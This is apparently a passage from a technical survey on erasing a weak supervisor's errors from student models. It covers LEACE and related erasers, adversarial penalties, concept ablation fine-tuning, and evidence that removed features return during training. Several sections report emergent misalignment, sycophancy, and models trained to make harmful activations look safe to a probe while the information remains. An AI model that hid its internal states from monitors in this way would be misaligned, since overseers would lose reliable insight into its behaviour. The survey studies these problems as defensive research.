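Other recent designs are useful mainly for their training setups. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) trains small add-on modules for a language model against an adversary that predicts race. Each step uses a batch of ordinary training examples and a separate, race-balanced batch for the adversary. A weakly supervised student could be trained the same way, with weak labels in the first batch and trusted labels in the second. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) studies biased training labels, which is closer to weak supervision, but its adversary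 predicts gender rather than whether a label is wrong. The adversary's learning rate is five times the main network's, which should help it keep up with that network.

### Aiming the adversary at the supervisor's errors

Removing E with an adversary would be harder than removing race or gender. Elazar and Goldberg's networks learned from labels that, in the balanced data, had no built-in connection to race or gender, so they gained little by keeping that information. But a student that copies the balanced grader's mistakes lowers its loss by 0.72 bits per proof. If the adversary is at chance while a freshly trained attacker does better, the student gets that reduction with almost no penalty, whatever λ is. The leakage would probably be at least as large as in the experiments with race and gender.

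The adversary would also have far less data than Elazar and Goldberg's, which had more than 160,000 labeled tweets and still missed information. A set of 300 trusted proofs contains only about 60 of the grader's errors, so an adversary that always predicts "no error" would be 80% accurate. Balancing errors and correct labels within each value of Y would make chance accuracy 50%, as in Elazar and Goldberg's tests, but leave only about 120 proofs.

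Parikh and colleagues' results support giving the adversary Y. The spuriousness score can then show whether the penalty worked. If a student trained on true labels is right on 90% of the examples the grader got wrong, and the penalized student is right on 60%, the score is 0.33, regardless of the adversary's accuracy. Training the same student with λ = 0 would show how much of any improvement came from the penalty rather than the rest of the training setup.

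## Experiments that erase information from frozen representations

Erasure is easier to test than an adversarial penalty because the network can stay fixed. Researchers run the network once on a dataset, save the representations, edit them and train new classifiers on them. None of the networks in this section learned from a weak supervisor. Most of the experiments erase an attribute such as gender or race, and the last two use models that learned to copy a fictional character's mistakes.

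### Gender and parts of speech

The first experiments with *LEACE*, from 2023, used models that are now old. In one, the researchers erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and then predicted each person's profession. Logistic regression could no longer recover gender, while accuracy on professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The predictions also became less biased. Within a profession, the typical gap between the shares of women and men that the classifier identified correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

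Another experiment erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from one layer of BERT at a time. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to hide 18 categories. INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common category.

Erasing a concept at every layer harms text prediction far more. The researchers erased part-of-speech information from the LLaMA and Pythia language models and measured how well the models still predicted text. One control removed the same number of random directions from each layer. Another used spectral attribute removal (SAL), an earlier linear method that doesn't adjust for correlations between features. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column is for a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

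| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

After LEACE erased part-of-speech information, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than token frequencies alone. Some loss is inevitable, because parts of speech help to predict words. But SAL erases the same information and does much more damage, so part of the damage comes from the erasure method. Erasing a supervisor's label from every layer of a student could harm the student in both ways, by removing useful information, since the label overlaps heavily with the truth, and through the method itself.

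### Nonlinear attackers and the cost of stopping them

Akbari and colleagues compared Obliviator, their nonlinear eraser, with INLP and several nonlinear methods, but not with LEACE. They attacked each edited representation with three runs of a small neural network and with seven support vector machines, classifiers that can draw curved boundaries, and reported the most accurate attack.

With the best earlier erasure method, an attacker could still predict gender from frozen BERT representations of biographies with accuracy about 8 percentage points above guessing. For race in two tweet datasets, the margins were 9 and 12 points. Only Obliviator reduced the attackers' accuracy to roughly chance.

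A weak attacker can make an eraser look better than it is. In a trial of a simplified Obliviator, the neural networks performed at chance while a support vector machine recovered the hidden attribute with about 80% accuracy. When Akbari and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine, because the information had been there from the start and the networks had only had trouble learning to use it.

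Obliviator loses substantial task accuracy when the attribute it hides predicts the answer. In one test, Akbari and colleagues hid race while preserving information about whether a tweet was happy or sad, and varied how strongly race and sentiment were correlated. In the 80% column below, 80% of happy tweets were in African-American English and 80% of sad ones were in Standard American English. The entries are accuracies at predicting sentiment.

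| Attacker's accuracy on race | 50% match | 60% match | 70% match | 80% match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

When race was not associated with the label, hiding race reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. When the two matched 80% of the time, which is how often the example grader agrees with the truth, hiding race reduced accuracy by almost 15 points, to not much better than chance. Akbari and colleagues attribute the decline to skewed sampling, which biases their estimate of how strongly race and the representation depend on each other. Even with a perfect estimate, Zhao and Gordon's bound limits a classifier whose predictions are independent of race to 70% accuracy on data with an 80% match.

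This version of Obliviator did not use sentiment labels, and newer methods lose less task accuracy. Simai and colleagues compared their encoder-decoder with Obliviator on BERT's representations of biographies. When attackers could predict gender with only about 56% accuracy, close to chance, the encoder-decoder kept profession accuracy at about 74%. Obliviator kept it at 61% with profession labels and 56% without them. The accuracy lost to nonlinear erasure therefore depends a lot on the method. Hiding a useful grader's verdict would probably reduce accuracy more than erasing gender did, because the verdict is a much stronger clue to a proof's validity than gender is to someone's profession.

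### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

He and colleagues tested LEACE itself against nonlinear attackers. They used CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled for attributes such as smiling or wearing earrings. In each of 85 attribute pairs, one attribute was the task, corresponding to the truth Y, and the other was the information to hide, corresponding to the supervisor's label W. They took representations from four frozen image models, and no person appeared in both the training and test photographs.

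After LEACE, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as the method guarantees. On new people, linear attackers reached 0.54–0.55 and small neural networks 0.86–0.90. LEACE therefore protected fairly well against linear attackers on new data but gave almost no protection against nonlinear ones.

He and colleagues also gave the attacker the task label and measured its AUROC only among people with the same label. This conditional AUROC was still 0.86–0.90 after LEACE. The attackers kept 92–97% of their original advantage over chance, depending on the image model.

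The linear part of this leak grew with the strength of the association. He and colleagues measure association the way Zhao and Gordon's bound defines Δ. For the pair of smiling and high cheekbones, it is the share of people with high cheekbones who are smiling minus the share of everyone else who are smiling. For CLIP, one of the four image models, a linear attacker given the task label reached a conditional AUROC of 0.58 on average, and 0.62 in the most strongly associated third of pairs. This fits the theorem that hiding an attribute globally must leave a linear leak within the task groups if the task signal survives.

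The choice of audit made less difference. An ordinary AUROC exceeded the conditional one by only 0.003 on average, and by about 0.01 in the third of pairs with the strongest association. The difference grew with association, but the smiling-and-cheekbones pair accounted for much of that trend.

TC-LEACE helped most when the two attributes were strongly associated. To see where task performance was lost, He and colleagues looked at pairs of photos that differ in both attributes. In the most strongly associated third of attribute pairs, LEACE's effect on these photo pairs lowered the linear classifier's AUROC by 0.031–0.039, and TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of that loss. For weakly associated attributes, TC-LEACE did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it can remove two directions where LEACE removes one. Across all 85 attribute pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant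 after correction for multiple tests. TC-LEACE also barely reduced the nonlinear leak, lowering conditional AUROC by less than 0.01.

Most of these pairs are too weakly associated to resemble a weak supervisor. The association is 0.6 for the example grader with balanced errors and 0.75 for the one with one-sided errors. Only one pair, smiling and high cheekbones, has a similar association, at 0.68. The next strongest pair is at 0.44, and the strongest third of the pairs averages 0.23.

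### Chest X-rays and the tubes that treat them

The other experiment by He and colleagues is a closer match. The task was to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, and the information to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. Of 19,237 images, 3,196 showed a collapsed lung, 1,423 showed a tube, and 1,253 showed both. The association between the two was 0.77. A supervisor that answered "yes" whenever an image showed a tube would be 89% accurate, and most of its mistakes would be missed collapsed lungs.

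The table gives AUROCs for RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays. The tube results use either a linear or a neural attacker, whichever performed better on validation data, except where the table specifies a linear attacker.

| What the classifier predicts | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
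| Tube, from the representation alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

LEACE greatly reduced the linear classifier's ability to detect collapsed lungs, and TC-LEACE avoided 76% of that loss. The conditional leak was about the same with either method, so LEACE's larger loss in performance gave no additional protection among patients with the same diagnosis. Neither method reduced a neural network's performance much.

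An ordinary audit would rank the two erasers in the wrong order, as in the two-number example. An attacker given only the representation predicted the tube better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE. But the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886, which is higher than the attacker scored in either case.

LEACE hurt the linear classifier most on cases the imaginary supervisor got right. Before erasure, the classifier ranked collapsed lungs with a tube above images with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube 95% of the time. That rate fell to 61% after LEACE and 89% after TC-LEACE. When collapsed lungs without a tube were compared with the same images, the rate fell less, from 89% to 81% after LEACE and 85% after TC-LEACE. The second comparison contains no tubes, so TC-LEACE's advantage there can't come from using the tube as a shortcut.

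The classifier had been using that shortcut. Its score for a collapsed lung predicted the tube with an AUROC of 0.909, higher than the true diagnosis would give. The AUROC fell to 0.569 after LEACE and 0.835 after TC-LEACE. In a student, the original score would resemble partial imitation of the supervisor. LEACE overcorrects by also hiding the association that would be present in correct answers, and TC-LEACE comes closer to the result expected from a truthful student.

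Rare combinations limited TC-LEACE, because each eraser had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from only about 100 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. Among new patients without a collapsed lung, a linear attacker reached a conditional AUROC of 0.651 after TC-LEACE, slightly more than the 0.608 after LEACE. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the same images that the attacker targeted, these figures fell to 0.502 and 0.564. The guarantee therefore holds as the mathematics predicts, but it needs enough examples of each kind of error. Even with the erasers fitted on the targeted images, a neural attacker still reached 0.655 after TC-LEACE and 0.740 after LEACE.

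One defense, taken from earlier work on medical images, made the leak worse. It regresses the representation on the attribute and subtracts the fitted part, much as oracle LEACE does, and it raised a neural attacker's conditional AUROC from 0.877 to 0.944. The method shifts the representation of every image with a tube by the same amount, which includes the average difference between collapsed and healthy lungs. Among patients with the same diagnosis, this shift helps to identify those with tubes. Subtracting a grader's verdict in the same way could make the grader's mistakes easier to find.

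### Reading the truth from a model that copies mistakes

The Quirky Models benchmark, which Mallen and Belrose developed with two colleagues, addresses the question of imitation more directly. It consists of 96 language models, each fine-tuned on one of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. Each model learns to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contains "Bob". On addition problems with "Bob" in the prompt, for example, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

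The researchers then froze the models and trained probes on Alice's prompts to predict the right answer. The model also answers those prompts correctly, so a probe could learn to read either the truth or the model's upcoming output. Testing the probe on Bob's prompts can show which it learned, because there the model's output can differ from the right answer.

Most probes from the middle layers tracked the truth. The best ones compared the model's activations after the two possible answers to each question. On Bob's prompts, they recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. A developer might have to train probes this way if people could check only easy cases. The probes recovered 75% of the gap in this test, reaching an AUROC of about 0.79 where the gap ran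 from 0.53 to 0.87.

The method's performance varied a lot by task. In the harder test, it recovered 86% of the gap on questions about whether one sentence contradicts another, but only 40% on science questions. Generalization also became less predictable in later layers, which are closer to the model's answer.

Methods that learn without truth labels did worse. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores, and needs labels only to decide which end means "true". It recovered 54% of the gap when fitted on Alice's easy questions, but 15% when its training examples included Bob's prompts. The second case is closer to the situation of a developer with no trusted labels.

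As in Burns and colleagues' experiments, the truth could still be read from the models' representations when their answers repeated someone else's mistakes. Probes trained on Bob's answers also didn't simply follow the model's answers when the name changed to Alice. This suggests that the models also represent Bob's rule separately from their answers, which would make it a possible target for erasure.

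However, the models trained on correct answers as well as wrong ones, and the prompt always named the character to imitate. A student trained only on a weak supervisor's labels has neither advantage. The fine-tuning was also light, changing the network only through small add-on matrices.

### Erasing distractions from a truth probe

EleutherAI used LEACE on Quirky Models in a project called VINC-S, short for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. Its aim was to find a direction w in the activations that tracks the truth more reliably. VINC-S chooses the direction that maximizes

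$$w^\top\left(\alpha A_{\text{var}} + \beta A_{\text{inv}} + \gamma A_{\text{cons}} + \sigma A_{\text{sup}}\right)w, \qquad \lVert w\rVert = 1.$$

The first matrix favors directions along which different statements get very different scores. The second favors similar scores for paraphrases, the third favors opposite scores for a statement and its negation, and the last uses trusted labels to separate true statements from false ones. The weights α, β, γ and σ set the relative importance of the matrices. The solution is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, so finding it requires no gradient descent.

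LEACE removed distracting information from the activations about which paraphrase the model was given and whether the text was the positive or negative version of a statement. Neither has much to do with the supervisor's mistakes. Both are also easy to target because the researchers generate the variants themselves and already know the labels.

The gain was small. Averaged over all layers, the best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648 when probes trained on Alice's easy questions were applied to Bob's hard ones. A probe that used only the difference between the average activations of true and false statements reached 0.63, and an earlier method based on contrasting statements reached 0.611. EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful.

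This comparison is weak evidence against erasure. The two simpler methods are special cases of VINC-S with some weights set to zero, so they presumably used the same erasure, and the comparison measures the effect of the weights. EleutherAI also did not erase Bob's beliefs. The benchmark allows a direct test because it has both the correct answer and Bob's answer for every question. A conditional eraser could remove Bob's answer separately for each value of the correct answer, and the same probes could be used to test whether that makes the truth easier to read.

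### What freezing the network leaves out

A frozen network can't adapt to erasure, which makes these experiments easy to interpret but can bias their results. Later layers were trained on the original representation and can't learn to work without the erased part, so the experiments that scrub LLaMA and Pythia may overstate the long-run damage. The network also can't store the information in another form, so the experiments may overstate how long the protection lasts.

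In the LEACE paper, refitting the profession classifier to the edited BERT representations raised its accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1%, but it also widened the gap between women and men from 0.084 to 0.158. Refitting this one linear layer undid about two thirds of the reduction in bias, although gender was still linearly guarded and BERT itself had not changed. A student that continues to train on weak labels can change every layer, and its training loss directly rewards it for reproducing the supervisor's mistakes. The paper leaves open whether gradient descent would get around erasure by encoding the concept nonlinearly.

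## Experiments in which training continues after removal

A student that keeps training on weak labels can rebuild whatever an eraser removed. The eraser edits the representation H, but the student still receives the whole proof. The grader's verdict depends only on the proof, so the student can always recompute it. Whether it does depends mainly on whether the training loss rewards it.

### Why weak labels pull a feature back

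Suppose the grader misjudges 20% of valid proofs and 20% of invalid ones, and a truthful student gives "accept" a probability of 80% on valid proofs and 20% on invalid ones. Of 1,000 proofs, half of them valid, the grader accepts 400 valid proofs and rejects 100. Each accepted valid proof pushes the student's probability up with a force of 0.2, the gap between label and prediction, and each rejected one pushes it down with a force of 0.8. Each group's pushes total 80, so they cancel, but only as long as the student can't tell the two groups apart. Once any part of the network begins to distinguish them, the gradient strengthens that part.

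Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, work out how fast this happens in a two-layer linear network. The researchers, from the interpretability company Goodfire, place a fixed projection P between the layers. Let f be the unwanted feature, b the direction along which the first layer writes it, w the output layer's weights, and δ the prediction minus the label. During training, b changes at the rate

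$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\,\mathbb{E}[\delta f]\; P w.$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain b, so the feature starts to grow back immediately, even after a perfect erasure. It grows along Pw, the part of the output weights that the projection leaves unchanged, which the output layer also uses to read everything else. In a deeper network with residual connections, every layer below the projection gets a similar signal to rebuild the feature.

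With verdicts coded as +1 and −1, the average of δY is 0 for the truthful student, so the gradient does not change how much it uses the truth. The average of δW is −0.32, and half of that comes from the fifth of proofs that the grader misjudged. The gradient therefore increases the student's use of W until the student imitates the grader. If the labels were true, a student that knew the truth would have a δ near 0 on every proof, and nothing would cause it to relearn an erased feature.

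The pull toward the supervisor's mistakes may be weaker in practice. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives conditions under which a student corrects its supervisor. Intuitively, the student can't fit the mistakes without making other errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, in the setting it analyzes, a student that stops training early enough predicts the true answer even on training examples with wrong labels. Burns and colleagues also found that stopping early helped on language tasks, where using true answers to choose when to stop raised the PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end. If students usually learn the truth before the mistakes, an erasure that only delays the mistakes could still be useful.

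### Which routes stay open

The experiments differ in how long the removal lasts. The table assumes that it acts at one layer.

| Form of removal | What it blocks at that layer | What the student can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Erase once, then train | Nothing after the first update | The old direction, other directions and neurons, nonlinear codes, later layers |
| Keep a fixed projection in place | The removed direction | Other directions, nonlinear codes, later layers |
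| Refit the eraser periodically | Each linear copy that a refit finds | Linear copies between refits, nonlinear codes, later layers |
| Keep an adversary training | Whatever the adversary can currently read | Codes that it can't read or hasn't caught up with, later layers |

Later layers are on every row because they can compute the verdict again from what the edit leaves.

### Erasing once and then training

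Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, fine-tuned small language models to find names in text. They then set to zero the weights of the half of the neurons that responded most specifically to location names. In DistilBERT, the F1 score fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then recovered to 0.915 after two more passes through the training data. The concept moved toward earlier layers, often into neurons that had already responded to words with similar meanings.

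The gradient argument predicts a quick return, because the retraining task required location names, much as fitting weak labels requires the grader's verdict. However, pruning half the neurons damages far more than one concept, so some of the recovery was probably general repair. In another model, DistilGPT2, pruning the location neurons lowered the F1 score to 0.385, while pruning the same number of random neurons lowered it to 0.219.

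A feature can also return when the new training data doesn't contain it. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks to recognize logical clauses. In networks this small, the clauses are visible in the weights. They erased one clause in three ways, fine-tuned for up to 60 epochs, and counted the clause as restored once the network recognized 80% of its examples.

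| How they erased the clause | Restored by training on other clauses | Restored by training on all clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the clause | 46% of networks | 100% |
| Subtracting a task vector, the weight change that comes from learning the clause | 83% | 100% |
| Distillation, which trains a student network without data on the clause | 0% | 0% |

The first two methods barely changed the network's weights. Fine-tuning then moved the weights back along almost exactly the path that erasure had taken, which random drift would not do. Distillation produced a different arrangement of weights, in which the missing clause had no obvious location. Training on that clause alone still restored it after a median of 17 epochs.

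Training on all clauses most closely resembles weak supervision, because weak labels mix the grader's mistakes with correct verdicts. The result for distillation is encouraging, but a large pretrained student has much more spare capacity than these networks.

### When the encoder can change

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied a network that compressed 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructed them (an autoencoder). They trained it to stop reconstructing one feature, B, while still reconstructing the other 15. In the main experiment, B and another feature, A, pointed in opposite directions along the same axis.

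When only the output layer could train, the output for B became almost useless for detecting B, with an AUROC of 0.505. The compressed representation hadn't changed, however, and restoring only the bias of B's output to its earlier value raised the AUROC to 0.815. The signal was still present, but below the threshold at which the output becomes positive. Recovery was partial, with the restored output detecting 35.5% of the inputs that contained B at a false positive rate of about 1%.

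The same repair failed when the encoder, the part that compresses the input, could train as fast as the output layer. Restoring the bias gave an AUROC of 0.501, compared with 0.820 for matching networks with a fixed encoder. A linear probe on the compressed representation fell from 0.867 to 0.511. A probe built from decision trees fell less, from 0.931 to 0.722, so some information survived, but a little noise lowered that probe's score to 0.502.

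A trainable encoder can also make a feature fade. To find out why, Samanta and colleagues took networks that already suppressed B and trained only the other 15 outputs. The strength with which the encoder wrote B fell from 0.2 to 0.0025. When they repeated this with inputs that never contained B, the strength stayed at 0.2. B was statistically independent of the other features, so it could only interfere with their outputs, and training reduced that interference by weakening B.

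A grader's habits have the opposite effect on the loss, because they help predict the labels. Changes to the encoder removed B, and a student that is free to make such changes could probably also rebuild its representation of the grader's habits.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

The strongest evidence that removal can change what a model learns comes from concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which keeps a projection in place throughout fine-tuning. kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, tested it mainly on emergent misalignment. This is the tendency of models that learn a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, to start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method works as follows:

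1. Fine-tune the model normally and record its activations on the training data or on its own answers to generic chat prompts.
2. Find candidate directions. One option is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations before and after fine-tuning differ most. The other is a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once.
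3. Read the text that scores highest or lowest on each candidate, and choose those that represent an unwanted concept. For insecure code, some of the chosen directions responded to text about crime, violence or secrets.
4. Fine-tune the original model on the same data while projecting the chosen directions out of its activations. This also removes them from the gradients on the backward pass.
5. Take the projection away and use the model normally.

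CAFT with PCA reduced the rate of misaligned answers by a factor of 18 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6 in Mistral-Small-24B, and the models still wrote insecure code. Training on fewer examples gave a worse trade-off between avoiding misaligned answers and learning to write insecure code, so CAFT wasn't just slowing down learning. Removing random directions, or the top-ranked ones without inspecting them first, also worked less well.

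The result is persuasive because the removed directions are available again when people use the model. If CAFT had only blocked the misaligned concepts temporarily, they could have returned at that point, but the model had learned the task without them.

It is less clear whether concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) harms task performance. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* reports a tenfold reduction without worse performance on the training task. But *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) lists a task score of 84.8% for CAFT with PCA and 93.9% for ordinary fine-tuning.

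Two other tasks are closer to the proof grader, because a misleading cue predicted the right answer in all the training data. In one, the model had to choose a pronoun by grammar, but stereotypes about professions favored the same choice. In the other, each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions, and the model had to learn which one to answer. Ordinary fine-tuning usually failed on test data where the cue predicted the wrong answer. CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases, and sparse autoencoders found better directions than PCA.

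CAFT did not always work. It failed on a pair of grammar questions, one on subject-verb agreement and one on pronouns, because kh4dien and colleagues had trouble finding features that separated the two. They also warn that a removed subspace can be "leaky", and that a model kept from learning one unwanted concept might learn another. A supervisor's habits could be at least as hard to isolate as a point of grammar, particularly if nobody knows what those habits are.

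These tasks also differ from weak supervision because the intended rule fit every training label, so a model could give up the misleading cue and still reach a low loss. Under weak supervision, a truthful student can't fit the labels on proofs that the grader misjudged, so the gradient keeps pushing it to recover the removed feature.

### How a fixed projection fails

Fixed directions can fail even when the model doesn't need the removed feature. Fel and colleagues trained an image model, DINOv2, to tell waterbirds from landbirds using 2,066 pictures in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. They penalized the classifier for relying on the direction that represented the background. When this direction was fixed, the classifier stopped using it, but the network began to represent the background along another direction. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps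 prevented this, and accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from about 85% to 95%.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues found a similar leak in a language model trained on insecure code. They used labeled examples of misaligned answers to find a direction, then kept it fixed and removed it from the gradients instead of the activations. The misalignment rate rose from 0.6% after one epoch to 3.3% after two, close to the 4.0% of ordinary fine-tuning. They attribute the increase to the model learning new directions for the same trait.

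Their own method, GRASP, finds the directions to block by first fine-tuning the model normally and taking the strongest single pattern in each weight matrix's change. It then starts over and blocks updates along those patterns. Misalignment stayed at 0.0% after two and three epochs, and the task score reached 92.3%. GRASP needs no labels for the unwanted trait, which would be convenient for weak supervision. But it relies on this trait affecting the weights more strongly than the task does. With a fairly accurate supervisor, the strongest pattern could instead reflect the truth, and GRASP would then block it.

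*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) shows how much the timing and location of a projection matter. Nadaf found a small subspace for reckless personas in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training, then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice.

| Where and when Nadaf removed the subspace | Effect on misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| From activations, throughout fine-tuning | Fell from 27.7% to 0.0% |
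| From activations, only after fine-tuning | Fell by about a third |
| From weight gradients, throughout fine-tuning | No real change (26.7% to 26.6%) |

Removing a random subspace of the same size from the activations during fine-tuning left the rate at 27.5%. GRASP takes its directions from the weight changes that fine-tuning makes, whereas Nadaf derived the subspace from activations, and it may have overlapped little with those changes. The failure of the gradient version therefore doesn't contradict GRASP. Nadaf also edited the subspace out of a fine-tuned model's weights and then looked for it again. Even without further training, about 97% of the persona direction was still inside the subspace.

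The drawback of the successful projection was that the model also stopped giving the harmful advice in its training data. Its score for following that data fell from 0.902 to 0. That score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so the two aren't independent. Still, if the labels themselves express the removed trait, a projection that works should stop the model from fitting them. For a weakly supervised student, this would be desirable where the grader is mistaken and harmful everywhere else.

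Pushing harder against an unwanted direction can make the result worse. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) steered a model away from the persona during training on bad medical advice, instead of projecting the persona out, and misalignment increased. Nadaf reports 24% before and 51% after, from a single run of each kind. The suggested explanation is that steering makes the persona's score negative and training then compensates. An adversarial penalty that overshoots might have the same effect.

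### Refitting the eraser

If a removed feature moves to a new direction, an obvious response is to find that direction and remove it too. Fel and colleagues tested this in a small residual network with one nonlinear layer below the eraser and one above. The unwanted feature really did help to predict the labels. The best possible accuracy was 80.6% with it and 65.2% without it. In this respect the network resembles a student whose grader has predictable habits. The outcome depended on how often they refitted the eraser:

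- With refits every 20 steps or more, the feature returned in linear form between refits, and a linear probe explained 90–93% of its variance. Each new erasure lowered accuracy to about 50%, well below 65.2%, because the feature had grown back along directions that also carried useful information.
- With refits every 10 steps or fewer, a linear probe explained at most 1.4% of its variance, but a small neural network explained 99%. Accuracy was 80% even immediately after a new erasure, so the eraser no longer affected what the network used.

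In the second case, the network stored roughly the product of the unwanted feature and a useful one. Linear erasure leaves this product intact because it is uncorrelated with the unwanted feature. The next nonlinear layer can then turn it back into a readable form. The product resembles the XOR that a scrambled simulator could use, except that here the network learned to use it through ordinary gradient descent. The encoding was already present before training continued, since a neural probe could read the feature immediately after the first erasure. Training amplified the encoding and taught the next layer to read it.

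The results come from a single run of a toy network, but a larger model behaved similarly. Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at the ninth layer of DINOv2 and trained the whole model. A new linear probe for the background then reached an AUROC of only 0.59 at that layer, while a nonlinear one exceeded 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again.

The effect of erasure therefore depends on where the eraser is placed. When Fel and colleagues removed the nonlinear layer above the eraser in the toy network, the code was still present but the output could no longer use it, and accuracy fell to 50%. Erasing just before a linear output layer would also prevent a student's output from using such a code, but the linear copies that form between refits would remain a problem.

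### Keeping an adversary in training

A continuously trained adversary is similar to an eraser refitted at every step, but it acts through the gradient and can't guarantee that any information has been removed. Elazar and Goldberg's attackers recovered hidden attributes from small networks after such training. Fel and colleagues tested a similar method on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, using a linear probe that detected harmful answers. They penalized the model whenever the probe classified its activations as harmful, and refitted the probe after every update.

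Harmful behavior decreased, with Mistral's harmfulness score on one benchmark falling from 0.70 to 0.16. The information was still present, but the original probe became worse at detecting it. Within 50 updates, that probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64, while a newly fitted linear probe still reached 0.84–0.86. Refitting the probe during training did not preserve the original probe's performance any better than leaving it fixed.

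After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. The information was still there with its sign flipped, which can also happen under gradient reversal. When Fel and colleagues used the probe's score only as a reward for the generated text, with no gradient through the activations, the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84–0.86.

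This setup differs from gradient reversal because it trained harmful activations to look safe instead of making the two kinds indistinguishable. But it shows that an adversarial signal can improve a model's answers while leaving the targeted information easy to read. That might be good enough for a student, since the aim is truthful answers.

### When removed features return

The experiments fit together fairly well if we ask whether each model could fit its training data without the removed feature.

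| Experiment | Removal | Could the model fit its data without the feature? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lo and colleagues | Once | No | Returned within two epochs |
| Kodama and colleagues, other clauses only | Once | Yes | Often returned after shallow erasure, never after distillation |
| Samanta and colleagues, trainable encoder | Penalty on one output | Yes | Mostly faded |
| kh4dien and colleagues | Fixed projection | Yes | Large lasting improvement in most tasks |
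| Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, labeled direction | Fixed, in the gradients | Yes | Mostly returned in the second epoch |
| Fel and colleagues, toy network | Frequent refits | No | Returned as a nonlinear code |

The removed feature came back when fitting the training data required it. Otherwise, the result depended on how thoroughly the method removed the feature and how well the researchers had chosen the directions. Fitting weak labels requires the feature wherever the supervisor's mistakes are predictable, so removal would probably work less well in a weakly supervised student than CAFT's results suggest.

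None of these experiments used weak labels. The closest is another test by Fel and colleagues, in which the flaw came from preference data. They trained OLMo 3, an open language model, to prefer answers from a large model over answers from a much smaller one. The large model was also far more sycophantic, and OLMo became more likely to abandon correct answers when a user objected. Fewer than 1% of the training examples looked sycophantic to an AI judge, and filtering the data barely helped.

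Penalizing the model's reliance on a sycophancy direction worked much better. The penalty was the square of

$$(\nabla s \cdot v)\,(h \cdot v),$$

where s is how strongly the model prefers one answer to the other, h is its internal representation and v is the sycophancy direction. The first factor measures how much the preference depends on that direction, and the second measures how strongly the direction is present. With the right penalty strength, sycophancy stayed near its level before preference training, while benchmark scores improved about as much as usual. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Keeping v fixed worked, and so did refitting it. A new linear probe could still detect sycophancy perfectly afterward.

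The sycophancy came from the models that produced the training answers, much as a student model might pick up its grader's habits. But OLMo fit the preference data almost as well without becoming sycophantic, so getting around the penalty would have lowered its loss only slightly. Training would push a student of the proof grader much harder to get around a penalty, because imitating the grader would lower the student's loss by 0.50 nats per proof.

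## Experiments with weak supervisors and strong students

An ideal learner with unlimited data would copy every predictable mistake in the proof grader's labels, but real students copy only some of their supervisors' mistakes. A penalty or an eraser can improve a student's performance by at most the amount that those copied mistakes lower it.

### How often students repeat mistakes

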